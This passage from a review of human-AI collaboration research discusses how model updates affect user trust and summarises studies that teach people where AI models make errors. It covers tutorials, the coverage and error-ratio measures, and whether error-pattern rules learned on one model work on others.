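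Developers can easily make an incompatible update by accident. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every program, but compatibility scores ranged from 40%, for a program that predicted deaths in hospital, to 76%. A developer can raise the score by penalizing errors during training on cases the old version got right. Small increases in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility reduced it more.

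*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that simply telling users about an update can help restore trust after failures, though this is useful only if the new version is reliable enough to justify that trust.

Users may also do little to find out what has changed. In the chat logs studied in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), people settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five sessions, although they kept bringing new tasks. This is evidence about wording, not trust, but people who always ask in the same way could miss new abilities or faults.

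### Teaching people where a model fails

A course could teach users a model's strengths and weaknesses directly instead of leaving them to discover these on their own. In an early experiment, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) taught people the patterns a program had found in hotel reviews, but not the program's mistakes. All the reviews were written by people, half of whom had never stayed at the hotel. The simple program identified the fake reviews with 86% accuracy, partly because they often contained the word "Chicago". People imagining a stay tend to name the city instead of describing particular places.

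Lai and colleagues randomly assigned 480 people to one of five short tutorials or to none. Some tutorials gave guidelines, some gave ten examples with the informative words highlighted, and one gave both. Afterwards, people in the tutorial groups answered correctly about 60% of the time. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples produced a significant improvement over no tutorial. The combined tutorial did not, although 90% of the people who took it called it useful.

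In a second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial. During the test, some also saw coloured highlights on words typical of real and fake reviews, and they reached about 70% accuracy. People apparently found the patterns hard to remember or apply unaided, and many could not see why a word such as "Chicago" should matter. That cue might also mislead them about New York hotels, where a guest could mention Chicago as a comparison. The program had judged all ten tutorial examples correctly, so the tutorial never showed learners when it was wrong.

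Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people when to ignore an AI. Their program found groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group, for example as "highways at night with no cars". In the lesson, people judged an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read whether to use the AI for such cases. They then repeated the examples they had got wrong.

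The researchers tested the lesson on two tasks: finding traffic lights in blurred photographs with an image-recognition model, and answering multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5. They measured reliance as how often people pressed a button to use the AI's answer.

| | Traffic lights: accuracy | Traffic lights: reliance | Questions: accuracy | Questions: reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
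| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person with AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Person with AI, after lesson | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |

The lesson raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points. A simpler lesson without the written descriptions reached 80.4%, too close to the full lesson's 82.6% to show that the descriptions helped. Relying on the AI more did not by itself ensure higher accuracy. People who took the full lesson and also saw advice on each photograph used the AI's answer 66.5% of the time but were right only 79.9% of the time.

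The lesson had almost no effect with GPT-3.5. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already tell when to be careful from the model's explanations, which sometimes included expressions of uncertainty.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons. A lesson can help only if a model's errors form patterns worth learning, so they calculated two figures for each type of problem:

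coverage = errors of this type / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors of this type / right answers of this type

If a model makes 100 errors in total and gets 11 fraction problems wrong and 19 right, fractions have a coverage of 11% and an error ratio of 0.58. Stringham and colleagues considered a type of problem worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model fails on at least a third of those problems.

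On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such problem types, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Someone who learned this pattern and never used GPT-4o for those problems would still face almost 89% of its errors. Grouping the problems differently might reveal more patterns, but a stronger model may have fewer patterns to teach.

Mozannar and colleagues' method also failed to find the known patterns accurately, so their lesson on GPT-3.5 may have taught the wrong things. Team accuracy doesn't always reflect what people have learned, because someone may correctly distrust an answer but be unable to find a better one. This is likely when people working alone get only 53% of the questions right. When Stringham and colleagues instead asked people to predict where a model would fail, teaching had a positive effect.

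People can also learn a system's errors through practice. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people played a question-answering game using machine translations of speech. Players who were fluent or intermediate in the original language got better at judging when the system would fail, while those with only basic knowledge struggled. Players easily noticed incomplete translations but had trouble with errors related to the topic. A transcript of the speech helped, but highlighting suspected errors encouraged people to rely on the system too much.

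### Whether a lesson about one model fits another

Neither Lai and colleagues nor Mozannar and colleagues tested whether their learners could judge a different model or a later version. Comparing the mistakes that different models make gives some idea of what to expect. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes automatic rules that catch one model's typical errors and reports how well they worked on other models.

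Whether rules learned from one model worked on others depended on the task. In summaries, the most common fault in every model was revealing a person's name, so a rule learned from one small model worked on the rest. Rules for chemical molecules and for MLIR, a code format that compilers use, transferred poorly because the models made different mistakes. In the programming language TypeScript, some rules that were sound for one model rejected valid code from others. A reviewer who had learned such a rule might catch some of a new model's errors, but would also raise more false alarms.
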